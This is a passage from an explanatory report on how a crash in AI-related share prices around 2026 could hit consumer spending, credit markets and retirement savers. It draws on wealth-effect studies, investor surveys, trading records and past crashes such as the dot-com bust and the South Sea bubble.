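Bivens acknowledges that share prices would not fall if the ratio dropped from 40 to 30 while profits grew by a third. Forecast profits for the S&P 500 rose 31% in less than ten months of 2026, so such growth is possible. If profits grew that much again while the ratio halved, Baker's loss would shrink from $40 trillion to about $28 trillion. But if data-centre orders dried up and profits fell by 20%, Bivens's modest drop in the ratio would produce a 40% fall in prices.

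| Calculation | Assumed fall | Loss | Spending cut per dollar lost | Fall in US consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 25% of $40 trillion | $10 trillion | 2 cents | 0.9% |
| Chinn | 26% of $51 trillion | $13.3 trillion | 3 or 5 cents | 1.9% or 3% |
| The Economist | About 38% (implied) | About $14 trillion | About 3.5 cents (implied) | 2.3% |
| Gopinath | "Same magnitude as the dotcom crash" | Over $20 trillion | About 3.7 cents (implied) | 3.5% |
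| Baker | 50% of $80 trillion | $40 trillion | 3 cents | 4% to 5.3% |

Baker's $40 trillion loss covers the whole American stock market, including shares that foreigners own, so American households would not bear all of it. He estimates the effect on spending using a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion, and the lower end seems closer to the households' share.

The older estimates now look small in dollar terms because the market kept rising afterward. By June 2026, households held roughly $61 trillion in stocks, by Chinn's count. The same 26% fall would cost them about $16 trillion, and a 49% fall about $30 trillion.

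### How much less people would spend

People who lose money on shares usually spend less afterwards, but the cut is a small fraction of the loss. This is the wealth effect, which economists measure in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. Three economists at the Federal Reserve, Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, estimated it from national data. Leaving out their separate treatment of government benefits, their equation is

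spending = α × income + β × wealth

where β is the wealth effect. Data from 1964 to 2011 gave a β of about 3.5 cents. After that, Americans spent persistently less than the equation predicted. It fitted much better when the researchers let β fall to 2.7 cents from 2012 onwards. On Econbrowser, Chinn takes their estimates as 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019.

Beach and her colleagues attribute the decline to the growing concentration of wealth. They estimate that the fifth of households with the highest incomes change their spending by only 0.8 cents per dollar of wealth, while everyone else changes it by 7.5 cents. If s is the top fifth's share of all wealth, the national average in cents is

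β = 0.8s + 7.5(1 − s)

The average is 3.4 cents when the top fifth owns 61% of wealth and 2.6 cents when it owns 73%.

If spending falls by 2.6 cents a year for each dollar of wealth lost, Gopinath's figure of a $20 trillion loss would mean $520 billion less spending a year. That is 2.3% of the roughly $22.5 trillion a year Americans were spending in the third quarter of 2026. It is also about 1.6% of national output, enough to cause a recession if the economy was already weak.

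Gopinath expected consumption growth to fall by 3.5 percentage points. Annual consumption was about $21 trillion when she wrote, so her forecast implies a cut of roughly $735 billion, or 3.7 cents for each dollar lost. Her effect is larger mainly because she assumed, at least implicitly, that people cut their spending more in response to a given loss. She may have used an older estimate of that response, or included knock-on effects such as layoffs at shops that lose customers. She also described the cut as if it would all come at once. If it were spread over two years, growth would fall by about half as much in each.

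By May 2026 Gopinath had raised her estimate of the damage to American output from 2 to about 2.5 percentage points, according to Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026). She said that more households now own shares and have more at stake. Households could therefore lose more money, but high-income households own most of the shares and cut their spending least for each dollar lost, so the boom has probably weakened that response.

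Even 2.6 cents may be too high for a fall in share prices, because it is an average for all wealth. When the Fed economists estimated separate effects, they got just over 5 cents for housing and slightly more than 1 cent for shares. The effect is smaller for shares partly because richer people own them. The consulting firm RSM calculates that each dollar of stock market gains produces only about 0.8 cents of spending, but it appears to have misread a chart. It treats 0.65 and 1.49 cents as the spending responses of the top fifth and of everyone else, when those figures are the two groups' contributions to an average and should be added together. Their sum, 2.1 cents, is the response expected based only on who owns the shares.

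Other evidence points to a stronger effect. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared American localities with different amounts of stock wealth. When share prices rose nationally, employment and pay rose more in places with more of this wealth, but only in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants. Employment did not change in industries that sell to the rest of the country. Other good news is unlikely to have caused this pattern, since it would probably have helped both kinds of business. Using a model, the paper estimates from these results that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by 3.2 cents a year.

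| Estimate of the wealth effect | Cents per dollar | Spending cut after a $20 trillion loss | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed economists, shares only | 1.2 | $240 billion | 1.0% |
| Fed economists, based on who owns shares | 2.1 | $430 billion | 1.9% |
| Fed economists, all wealth, 2019 | 2.6 | $520 billion | 2.3% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 3.2 | $640 billion | 2.8% |

The local comparison better separates the effect of share prices from that of everything else that changes with them, so relying on the lowest figure would be unwise. According to RSM, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also found that spending responds within a quarter but takes one to two years to show the full effect. A brief fall like the one in November might therefore have little effect, whereas a lasting one would still be reducing spending after news coverage of it had faded.

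These estimates come largely from ordinary rises and falls in wealth. It's unclear whether they apply to a 50% crash, which could frighten even people who own no shares into spending less.

### Investment and the world economy

A crash would also make it harder to pay for new data centres. Bivens and The Economist both thought this would matter less than the fall in consumer spending, partly because much of the equipment comes from abroad. In the first half of 2025, AI-related investment added only about 0.35 percentage points more to American growth than the same kinds of investment usually do.

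Those calculations are out of date. Baker estimates that AI investment has since reached nearly $1 trillion a year. If a third to a half of that pays for imports, a complete halt would remove between 1.5% and 2% of national output, about as much as the $520 billion cut in consumer spending. A complete halt is unlikely, because companies would finish many of the buildings they had started, but even a partial one would hurt construction workers and equipment suppliers. S&P Global's *AI Bubble Bursting Would Wipe Out 2.5 Million Jobs* (2025) describes a scenario in which the American technology sector alone loses 2.5 million jobs.

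Speaking to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), Ana Galvao of Bloomberg described a scenario that includes several of these effects. In this scenario, American shares fall 20%, uncertainty rises sharply, companies pay more to borrow and data-centre investment pauses. World output is 1.3% lower (about $1.6 trillion) in the first year, and American growth almost stalls.

The loss of share wealth explains less than half of that slowdown. A 20% fall in shares would cost American households about $12 trillion. If they cut spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by around $320 billion, or 1% of output. The IMF had forecast American growth of 2.3% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The rest of the slowdown in Galvao's scenario must come from expensive credit, uncertainty and the halt in building, so a scenario with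 a modest fall in shares can look as bad as one with a dot-com-sized crash.

In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a scenario in which energy prices stay high, share prices fall further and investors demand more compensation for risk. World growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). The OECD otherwise expects growth of 3.3% in both years, so the world economy would still grow by 2.6% and then 2.7%. These figures don't show the cost of an AI crash alone, because the scenario also includes an energy shock.

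In its main forecast, from October, the IMF already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. It still expects world growth to rise from 3.1% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2027, partly because it expects oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz to resume.

A change in the dollar's value could make foreign investors' losses larger or smaller. If a European's $100 of American shares fell to $50 and the dollar rose 10% against the euro, the shares would be worth as much in euros as $55 was before. If the dollar fell 10% instead, they would be worth only as much as $45 was. The dollar has usually risen in a crisis, but Gopinath thinks it may not this time, since it fell in 2025 when most people expected it to rise.

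Central banks and governments could offset some of the damage. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly after the dot-com crash, and both The Economist and Bivens assumed it would have room to cut them again. Since they wrote, it has been raising rates to fight inflation. Higher rates leave more room to cut, but the Fed may hesitate to do so while prices are rising quickly. Many governments also have much more debt than in 2000, which limits what they could spend.

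### How debt could spread the losses

Credit booms have made past recessions worse because lenders who lose money lend less to everyone else. Fairly small losses can be enough to cause this. A lender with $100 of loans and $10 of its own capital loses all of that capital if a tenth of the loans become worthless.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud computing companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government.

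Hyperscalers also have financial commitments that are harder to see than their bonds. The Bank estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments involve a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project. For example, a vehicle might raise $1 billion from investors and borrow $9 billion to build a data centre. Lenders accept the deal because a hyperscaler they trust has agreed to rent the building. The hyperscaler gets its computing power, but the $9 billion does not appear among its own debts.

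If AI revenue disappoints, the hyperscaler may have to keep paying rent for computers it doesn't need, or it may leave when the lease ends, before the vehicle has repaid the loan. If the data centre is then worth $6 billion and the vehicle still owes $8 billion, the investors lose everything and the lenders lose $2 billion, unless the hyperscaler has guaranteed the difference. An outsider cannot easily tell who would bear the loss, because it depends on the terms of each lease and guarantee.

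Computer chips are also poor security for a long loan. The OECD estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in the most advanced AI chips grows by 49% a year, Yicai reports. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much after two years (1.49² ≈ 2.2), so equally powerful new chips cost about 45% of the original price. A lender who financed 80% of the purchase would need to have recovered almost half the loan by then for the chips to cover the rest. The estimate probably exaggerates the problem for a whole data centre. The OECD finds that infrastructure costs, adjusted for quality, have fallen only 20% since 2023, and old chips can stay valuable while computing power is scarce.

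A fall in AI shares could also affect markets that have no direct connection with AI. Hedge funds often buy both shares and government bonds with borrowed money. After large losses on shares, they may have to sell bonds to repay their lenders, which pushes up the interest that governments pay. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified some recent market moves by reducing their borrowing, but the effects on other markets were limited. That is moderately reassuring, since companies on the Nasdaq had just lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a week. The Bank warns that a more severe shock could have wider effects.

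There is a good argument that shareholders would still bear most of the losses. Bivens contrasts the dot-com crash with 2008. Internet companies raised money mainly by selling shares, so when the online pet shop Pets.com failed, the losses fell mostly on its shareholders. In 2008, borrowers defaulted on home loans, firms that held those loans failed, and the failures hurt other firms that had lent to them. Bivens found that companies were paying for the AI boom mostly out of profits, and he saw little sign in national data of a dangerous rise in borrowing. The Economist likewise considered a broad financial crisis unlikely.

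Bivens makes the earlier crash sound simpler than it was, since telecoms companies had borrowed heavily and their lenders lost a lot of money too. But the banking system survived those losses, which supports his larger point. The more serious weakness is that both he and The Economist wrote before most of the borrowing of 2026. The hyperscalers' $305 billion of bonds is less than a third of Baker's estimate of a year's AI investment, so profits and shareholders probably still provide most of the money. In dollars, shareholders would almost certainly lose more than lenders. But whether the crash became a credit crisis would depend on the lenders' losses, and on whether those lenders had borrowed heavily themselves.

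A credit crisis could also reach people who thought they had avoided the stock market. Baker points out that insurers may have lent AI companies the money meant to pay retirees' annuities, which guarantee an income for life. State guarantee funds protect these customers if an insurer fails, but he considers many of the funds grossly inadequate.

### The same crash at three ages

Suppose all shares fall by 50%, roughly what the S&P 500 lost after 2000, and bonds keep their value. The table applies this to a 30-year-old, a 58-year-old and a 65-year-old who has just retired. The target-date fund holds 90%, 65% and 50% in shares at these ages. The 90% and 50% figures match Vanguard's plan, and the 65% figure is an approximation. The savings and yearly payments are invented but plausible.

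| Saver | Savings | Loss in a target-date fund | Loss in an S&P 500 fund | Yearly payment | Target-date loss in years of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | $40,000 | $18,000 (45%) | $20,000 | $6,000 in | 3 |
| 58-year-old | $250,000 | $81,000 (33%) | $125,000 | $12,000 in | Almost 7 |
| New retiree, 65 | $300,000 | $75,000 (25%) | $150,000 | $18,000 out | About 4 |

The 30-year-old loses the largest percentage but is probably in the best position, because this saver has yet to buy most of their shares and can now buy them at lower prices. Of each $6,000 paid in at the bottom, $5,400 would buy shares, which would be worth $10,800 if prices returned to their old peak. The benefit depends on a recovery, which took the Nasdaq fifteen years after the dot-com crash. For someone this young, losing a job in the recession could easily cost more than the fall in the account.

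The 58-year-old has less time to recover. The crash leaves $169,000, and seven more years of contributions add $84,000. Without any investment gains, this saver would reach 65 with about $253,000, almost exactly what they had before the crash. They could work longer, save more or plan to live on less. But the first two depend on keeping a job, and older workers who lose one in a recession often struggle to find another.

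The retiree's target-date fund would lose only half as much as an S&P 500 fund, but the retiree would have to keep selling investments to pay the bills and would have no new contributions to invest at low prices. Social Security would continue as normal, so retirees who rely on their savings for much of their income would be in the most danger.

### Why the order of returns matters to a retiree

Someone who neither adds nor withdraws money ends up with the same amount whether a crash comes early or late, because yearly returns can be multiplied in any order with the same result. For someone who withdraws money, the timing matters. The next table shows the retiree's $300,000 over twenty years. The fund loses 25% in one year and gains 6% in each of the other nineteen. The retiree takes out nothing, $12,000 or $18,000 at the end of every year.

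| Year of the 25% loss | Left after 20 years, no withdrawals | Withdrawing $12,000 a year | Withdrawing $18,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $680,800 | $239,300 | $18,600 |
| Year 10 | $680,800 | $315,900 | $133,500 |
| Year 20 | $680,800 | $364,900 | $207,000 |

Two retirees own the same fund, earn the same average return and make withdrawals of $18,000. The one who goes through the crash in the first year ends up with almost nothing, while the one who goes through it in the last year still has $207,000.

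Before the crash, the retiree's annual withdrawal of $18,000 is 6% of the savings. The fund also earns 6% in a normal year, so the balance stays at $300,000. A crash in the first year and that year's withdrawal reduce the balance to $207,000. The next $18,000 is 8.7% of what is left, and the money withdrawn can't benefit from later gains. Because the fund still earns only 6%, the balance shrinks faster each year.

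Smaller withdrawals make the order much less important. At $12,000 a year, or 4% of the original savings, the retiree who suffers the early crash still has $239,300 after twenty years. A retiree can also reduce the damage by spending less for the first few years after a fall, or by living on cash and bonds, provided shares recover before those run out.

Retirees would do somewhat worse than the table shows if they raised their withdrawals each year with inflation, and better if share prices rebounded quickly. The table is based on a lasting reversal, in which the fund earns its normal 6% after the crash but never gets an extra gain to make up for the loss.

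## Surveys and account records of small investors in falling markets

Those examples assume that savers keep the same fund throughout a crash, which not everyone does. Someone who sells after a 50% fall and buys back when prices have recovered half the lost ground will have only two-thirds of their original money when prices return to their peak, while someone who did nothing will have all of it. Savers' final losses therefore depend partly on what they do while prices are falling. Researchers study this using surveys of investors' expectations and records of their trades, which show that investors become much gloomier in a crash but most hardly trade.

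### Expectations follow past prices

The simple formula for a share's price can be rearranged to give the return a buyer should expect:

r = D ÷ price + g

If a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and the dividend grows 5% a year, a buyer can expect to earn 9% a year at a price of $25, but only 7% at $50. A higher price therefore means a lower future return, unless the company's prospects have improved. In surveys, however, most investors expect higher returns when prices are higher.

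*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six American surveys taken between 1963 and 2011. Gallup asked individual investors, often more than 700 at a time, how optimistic they were about shares over the next year. The finance professors John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked the chief financial officers of large companies a similar question. The other four surveys covered members of an investors' association, investment newsletters, individual investors questioned by Robert Shiller's project at Yale, and ordinary consumers.

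These groups became optimistic and pessimistic at about the same times. The correlation between Gallup's investors and the financial officers was 0.77, where 1 would mean their answers moved perfectly together. All the groups tended to expect higher returns after prices had risen. *The Return of Survey Expectations*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, plots the Gallup answers against the S&P 500's return over the previous twelve months, and the two lines almost coincide.

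Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that investors surveyed by Gallup in January 2000, two months before the dot-com peak, expected to earn about 14% over the next year. In February 2009, a month before the lowest point of the financial crisis, they expected about 4%. The S&P 500 lost 2% in the year after the January 2000 survey and 39% over three years, but gained about 50% in the year after the February 2009 survey.

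Greenwood and Shleifer doubt the objection that people who say they expect high returns may only mean that the economy is doing well, because Gallup's investors also put more money into share funds when they were optimistic, and a chief financial officer presumably knows what a return is. High expectations tend to come before low returns, but they explain only a small part of later returns, so a trader could not easily make money by betting against the surveys.

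If most investors want to buy after prices have risen, someone else has to sell to them. Some professionals seem to be more wary of high prices. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, cites two studies in which asset managers expected more from shares, compared with safe investments, when prices were low. Another study found no such pattern among institutions, so the evidence on professionals is mixed.

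### Vanguard clients in the crash of 2020

Since 2017, four researchers have surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard about their expectations every two months. They match the answers to the clients' accounts because a survey alone can't show whether pessimistic investors sell. The typical respondent was about 60 and had $225,000 at Vanguard, 70% of it in shares.

*Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2020) reports three surveys of investors. A regular survey went out on 11 February 2020, almost exactly at the market's pre-pandemic peak, and drew 2,390 replies. The researchers had planned an extra survey in case of a crash, and they sent it on 11 March, when the S&P 500 had fallen 19%. It drew 1,862 replies. A third survey, in April after a partial recovery, drew 2,414.

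Between February and March, the average return that clients expected over the next year dropped from 6.4% to 1.3%. The chance they gave to a further fall of at least 30% rose from 4.5% to about 8%. But the return they expected over the next ten years rose slightly, from 6.9% to 7.2% a year. They also disagreed much more. The most pessimistic tenth expected a gain of 2% or less in February and a loss of 10% or worse in March, while the expectations of the most optimistic tenth hardly changed.

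People who were most optimistic in February were the most likely to lower their forecasts in March. Of those who had expected a gain of more than 10%, 87% did so. Of those who had expected a loss, 63% raised their forecasts, perhaps because they thought the fall they had predicted was over. The percentages imply that this group had only about 32 people, so the 63% is rough.

By the end of March, about 70% of the clients had made no real change to their portfolios. The most optimistic third had reduced the share of their money in stocks by 1.05 percentage points through trading, and the most pessimistic third by 0.63 points. Even the optimists who traded reduced their average stock holding only from 68% to 64% of their portfolios, and they bought back some of what they had sold before the month ended.

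A textbook rule shows how small this reaction was. An investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset should choose

part in shares = (expected return − safe interest rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Under the standard portfolio rule, with standard values, investors should raise the portion of their portfolio in shares by 4.25 percentage points for each extra point of expected return. Across the whole Vanguard survey, Giglio and colleagues find that it rises by only about 0.7 points, or 1.1 after correcting for errors in people's answers. In 2020, the return that clients expected from shares above the safe rate fell by about 4 points. Under the rule, they would have cut the portion in shares by 17 points, but they sold less than one point's worth.

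Doing nothing also reduces exposure somewhat. If shares make up 70% of a portfolio and their prices fall by 20%, they make up only 65% afterwards. A client who had become a little more cautious might have thought that was about right. But this 5-point drop is still far from 17 points, and an earlier study of the same survey, *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019), suggests another reason. It found that a change in someone's beliefs does not predict whether they will trade. Beliefs affect what people do once they trade, but most people rarely reconsider their portfolios.

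In April 2025, just after President Trump's tariff announcement, expectations fell even further. For the first time since the survey began, the average client expected to lose money over the following year. The average client also put the chance of a fall of at least 30% at 12%, twice as high as before. This time the ten-year forecast fell too. Giglio and colleagues suggest that people saw the pandemic as temporary and the tariffs as a lasting change. If so, a loss of faith in AI could affect forecasts more as the tariffs did, since it would concern companies' profits for many years.

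Vanguard's clients are probably calmer than most investors, because the company is known for cheap index funds and for advising people to hold them. Only between 4% and a little over 10% of those invited answered the survey. Prices in the 2020 crash also reached their low within five weeks, so many clients may not have got round to selling.

### Transfers from small accounts to large ones

Trading during a boom and crash moves money between investors even if the price ends where it began. Suppose a small investor sells a share for $10, watches the price double, buys the share back for $18 and sees it fall to $15. The investor still owns one share but has $8 less in cash, and whoever took the other side of both trades has gained that $8.

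In *Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes*, An, Lou and Shi (2018) measured such transfers using daily records of all the roughly 40 million accounts on the Shanghai stock exchange. Shanghai's main index rose more than 150% between July 2014 and 12 June 2015, then fell 43% by late August. It recovered a little and ended the year almost a third below its peak. The last column of the table compares each group with investors who kept their original shares and never traded.

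| Household accounts, by size | Part of all household accounts | Net purchases before the peak | Net purchases after the peak | Gain or loss from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500,000 yuan | 85% | −128 billion yuan | +32 billion | −250 billion |
| 500,000 to 3 million | 12.5% | +280 billion | −137 billion | −42 billion |
| 3 million to 10 million | 2% | +282 billion | −196 billion | +44 billion |
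| Over 10 million | 0.5% | +709 billion | −473 billion | +254 billion |

The smallest accounts sold on the way up and bought after the peak, while the largest did the reverse. This transferred wealth from the smallest accounts to the largest, with an average loss of roughly 7,000 yuan ($1,100) per small account and an average gain of roughly 1.3 million yuan ($200,000) per large one. Each group started with 800 to 900 billion yuan in shares. Through trading, the bottom group lost 28% of its initial holdings and the top group gained 31%. In calmer years, the gains and losses were between 1% and 3%.

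About 40% of the transfer came from when people moved money into and out of the market and how much they moved, and 60% from which shares they bought. Shares that the largest accounts bought heavily tended to do better than others the following week, and those that the smallest accounts bought heavily tended to do worse. An and colleagues put this down partly to skill and partly to having more money available. Leaving out trades by the companies' own top executives, who might have had inside information, made almost no difference to the result.

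The 250 billion yuan is a loss compared with not trading. At the end of 2015 the index was about 70% higher than at the start of the period, so a small investor who had held on had done well. People who opened an account during the boom did worse, and about a third of the transfer came from them.

The largest accounts also had help selling their shares. After the crash began, the Chinese government told state-backed investors to support the market, and they bought many of the shares that households were selling. Large investors in another country might not have such a buyer.

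Americans showed a similar pattern after the dot-com peak. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues tracked who bought Nasdaq technology shares. Institutions and individuals could both buy more than they sold, because companies and insiders kept supplying new shares.

| Net purchases of Nasdaq technology shares | January 1997 to March 2000 | Following year |
|---|---|---|
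| Institutions | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |

In the year after the peak, when technology shares lost 73%, individuals put in about $47 billion. Daily records show that institutions began to withdraw in mid-March 2000, while customers of discount brokers bought faster. Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, had bet heavily on the boom, but Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* that the funds avoided much of the downturn by selling shares that were about to fall. Independent investment advisers, however, were still buying large amounts six months after the peak.

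In these two booms, institutions did most of the buying in America and large accounts did most of it in China, contrary to the popular story that amateurs inflate bubbles. In both countries, small investors were buying after the peak while many larger investors sold.

The transfer in China was possible because households traded often, replacing their holdings about once every three weeks on average. Many Americans never trade in their retirement accounts, so the Chinese results are a more relevant warning for people who trade AI shares on their phones than for those with an index fund in a 401(k).

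### Why retirement savers stay put

Contributions to a 401(k) come out of each paycheck automatically until the worker stops them, and they buy either a fund the worker chose years ago or the plan's default. *Discussion of "The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing"* (Parker, 2026) cites Vanguard figures showing that target-date funds made up 98% of the default funds in workplace plans at the end of 2023. To move their money in a crash, workers must log in, pick a different fund and confirm the change, so those who are only worried may never do it.

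This inertia protects savers from selling at the bottom, but it also keeps people in unsuitable funds. A 64-year-old with everything in an S&P 500 fund has much more to lose than a 30-year-old, yet is just as likely to leave the money there.

The managers of target-date funds do trade, and they buy shares after a fall. Suppose a fund keeps half its money in shares and half in bonds. If shares fall by 20%, they make up only 44% of the fund, and the manager must sell bonds and buy shares to return to half. The amount the manager must move is

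money moved = s × (1 − s) × x × the fund's value before the change

where s is the planned part in shares and x is how much more shares rose or fell than bonds. The half-and-half fund moves 5% of its original value. A young worker's fund, with 90% in shares, moves only 1.8%, because it has few bonds to sell.

Managers do this at different speeds. Some large funds that hold index funds adjust within a day, while funds that hold actively managed ones can take a month or two. NBER's *Target Date Funds and Stock Market Dynamics* (2021) reports that the typical fund closes about half the gap within the same quarter and most of the rest in the next.

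Whether a saver benefits from this rebalancing depends on what share prices do next. The 65-year-old retiree in the earlier example had $300,000 in a half-and-half fund, which fell to $225,000 when shares lost half their value. The manager would then move $37,500 from bonds into shares. If shares returned to their old peak, the retiree would have $337,500, compared with $300,000 without the move. If shares fell by another 20%, the retiree would have $202,500, compared with $210,000 without it. In a long decline, the manager would keep selling bonds to buy shares that were still losing value, at least until the fund's planned shift towards bonds outweighed these purchases.

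Parker, Schoar and Sun (2023), in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, estimate that target-date funds offset about a fifth of the buying and selling of American mutual funds by people who chase past returns. After the market rises 10% in a quarter, a typical share fund receives new money worth about 2.5% of its assets, but only about 2% if target-date funds own part of it.

Target-date funds and similar products buy too little to prevent a crash. They held nearly $6 trillion in 2021 and, by the formula above, would have moved at most $300 billion into shares after a 20% fall, less than 1% of what American shares were then worth. Parker and colleagues found that the funds' trading affected the prices of individual shares, but they could not detect an effect on the market as a whole. Parker finds credible more recent evidence that mechanical trading by many institutions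 together moves the whole market, but the effect mostly fades within two or three weeks. The funds' buying might therefore limit a fall in prices over a month, but it could not support prices for years.

### The lasting effect of a crash

Some investors who sit through a crash change their behaviour later. *Depression Babies*, by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, tests the common belief that people who lived through the 1930s stayed wary of shares for life. They used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the return on shares over each person's lifetime, giving more weight to recent years. People who had lived through low returns took fewer risks, expected lower returns from shares and were less likely to own any.

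Gorman (2009), in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, reports the size of the effect from an earlier version of the study. Households near the top of the range of lifetime returns were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those near the bottom, a large difference when only 28.5% of all households owned any. They also kept 5.7 percentage points more of their easily available money in shares.

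A crash should change young people's views of shares the most, because they have fewer other years to remember. To simplify the calculation, suppose the weight on each year's return declines in a straight line from last year back to the year of birth. Last year then has a weight of about 2 ÷ age, which is 6.7% for a 30-year-old and 3.3% for a 60-year-old. If shares lose 50% in a year instead of gaining 7%, the weighted average return is nearly 4 percentage points lower for the 30-year-old and about 2 points lower for the 60-year-old.

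A 30-year-old can gain from a crash by continuing to buy shares at low prices, but people of that age are also the most likely to stop wanting to own shares, which could cost them a lot.

The effect may not be universal. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that people raised in West Germany were more likely to hold shares if they had lived through stronger economic growth, but found no such pattern among people raised in communist East Germany. Malmendier and Nagel's data also end in 2007, when automatic enrolment was only starting to spread. A worker today who distrusts shares may still own them because an employer picked the fund. A crash would then probably have its lasting effect mainly on the money people invest outside workplace plans.

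### Bubbles in the laboratory

Nobody knows what a real share ought to be worth, so it is hard to prove that investors ever paid too much. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the value. The economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams did this in a study published in 1988, which many others have copied. In their best-known design, volunteers traded an asset that lasted for fifteen periods. At the end of each period it paid 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, an average of 24 cents, and all the traders knew this. The value at any time was simply

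value = 24 cents × number of payments left

The asset was worth $3.60 at the start, and its value fell by 24 cents each period. But in 14 of the 22 markets, prices rose well above that value and then crashed. There was no news about the payments, so news can't explain the rise and crash.

When the same people traded again, bubbles became smaller and less common, and by a third session prices usually stayed close to the asset's value. Twenty years later, Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Vernon Smith gave experienced traders much more cash and made the asset's payments more uncertain, and bubbles returned. The traders had apparently learned only how one particular market behaved.

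Another experiment, *Description and experience* (2016), looked more directly at memories of a crash, using a simulated market that followed the Spanish share index. Participants who lived through the market's history one period at a time took less risk than those who saw the same history as a graph. This fits with Malmendier and Nagel's results, and may be why reading about the dot-com crash doesn't make investors as cautious as losing money in it did.

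Students who trade for a few dollars are not much like workers with retirement accounts. But real markets also differ from the repeated sessions in ways that make bubbles more likely, since each boom involves a new technology and attracts people who weren't investing during the last one.

### Savers and investors in autumn 2026

About 96% of 401(k) savers at Fidelity kept or raised their savings rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That quarter ended on 30 September, six days before the S&P 500's record, so the figure can't show how savers reacted to the sell-off that followed. It can look like a sign of calm because Fidelity published it in the week after the worst of the sell-off.

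More recently, investors put $141 billion into share funds in the first 18 days of November, almost a third of the total for the year so far, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Hold More Than 40% of Financial Assets in Stocks* (2026). If that is right, many investors treated falling prices as a chance to buy. But the article does not name its data source, and the period ends two days before the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November. The total may also include money from professionals. Individuals were also buying technology shares after March 2000, so heavy buying early in a decline is not a reliable sign that the decline will be short.

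People who have borrowed to buy shares can't always hold on to them when prices fall, because their brokers may sell the shares. Loans of this kind from American brokers first passed $1 trillion in June 2025. The industry's regulator publishes the total about three weeks after each month ends, so the figure for November 2026 was not yet due in early December. It may have fallen, since Andrew Slimmon said that fast-moving investors had cut the bets on technology they made with borrowed money.

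Published results from the Vanguard survey end in August 2025, but past reactions allow a rough guess about November 2026. In the Gallup survey, a 20% change in prices moved the expected return by 1.8 points, so an 11.6% fall would lower it by about 1 point. Vanguard's clients reacted more strongly in 2020, and at that rate it would drop by about 3 points. Even with the larger drop, the average client would sell only about 2% of the portfolio, based on the usual link between beliefs and portfolios. Investors who judge shares by the past year also had little reason to despair, because the S&P 500 was still slightly higher on 20 November than at the start of 2026.

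### A fall that lasts for years

Calm during a few bad weeks is weak evidence of how people would behave in a long decline. The dot-com crash is better evidence. According to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, Americans put a record of about $309 billion into share mutual funds in 2000, although the market peaked that March. They put in only about $32 billion in 2001 and took out about $28 billion in 2002.

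Investors withdrew less than 1% of the money in those funds in 2002, the third year of the downturn. In 2008, a much more frightening year, they withdrew about $234 billion, or between 3% and 4%, though they were also adding money to exchange-traded funds. Most people kept their investments in both years, but the steady flow of new money that had helped push up share prices had stopped. A long reversal in AI stocks would probably look similar, with few savers selling everything and many gradually buying less.

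Today's savers might hold on even more firmly, because so many more of them are in default funds. But the younger ones have little experience of long slumps. Someone who started work in 2014 has never seen the S&P 500 take much longer than two years to regain a record high, and in 2020 and 2025 it took about six months or less. Buying after a fall has nearly always paid off quickly for these investors, which encourages them to keep doing it. Because they learn from recent returns, they would be encouraged to stop if it no longer paid off.

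Job losses would matter as much as lost confidence. A laid-off worker immediately stops contributing to a 401(k) and may have to withdraw from it to pay the bills. In a long recession, many people would therefore sell at low prices without losing faith in shares.

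## Public anger and new laws after past crashes

Savers who keep their shares through a crash may still want someone punished for it, and so may people who never owned shares but lost their jobs in the recession that followed. After past crashes, people were angry about fraud, unemployment, public money spent on rescuing banks, and their own losses. The mix of grievances varied from crash to crash, and it affected whom people blamed and what kind of laws they got.

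### The South Sea crash of 1720

The South Sea Company, founded in 1711 to trade with Spanish America, did little trading and mostly handled the British government's debt. In 1720 it persuaded holders of government debt to exchange it for company shares. The share price rose from about £120 in January to about £550 in early June, went much higher that summer, and had fallen more than three-quarters from its peak by the end of the year. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), a study of ten famous booms and busts, describes how the company bribed politicians and how most of the political class, including the king, came to own its shares.

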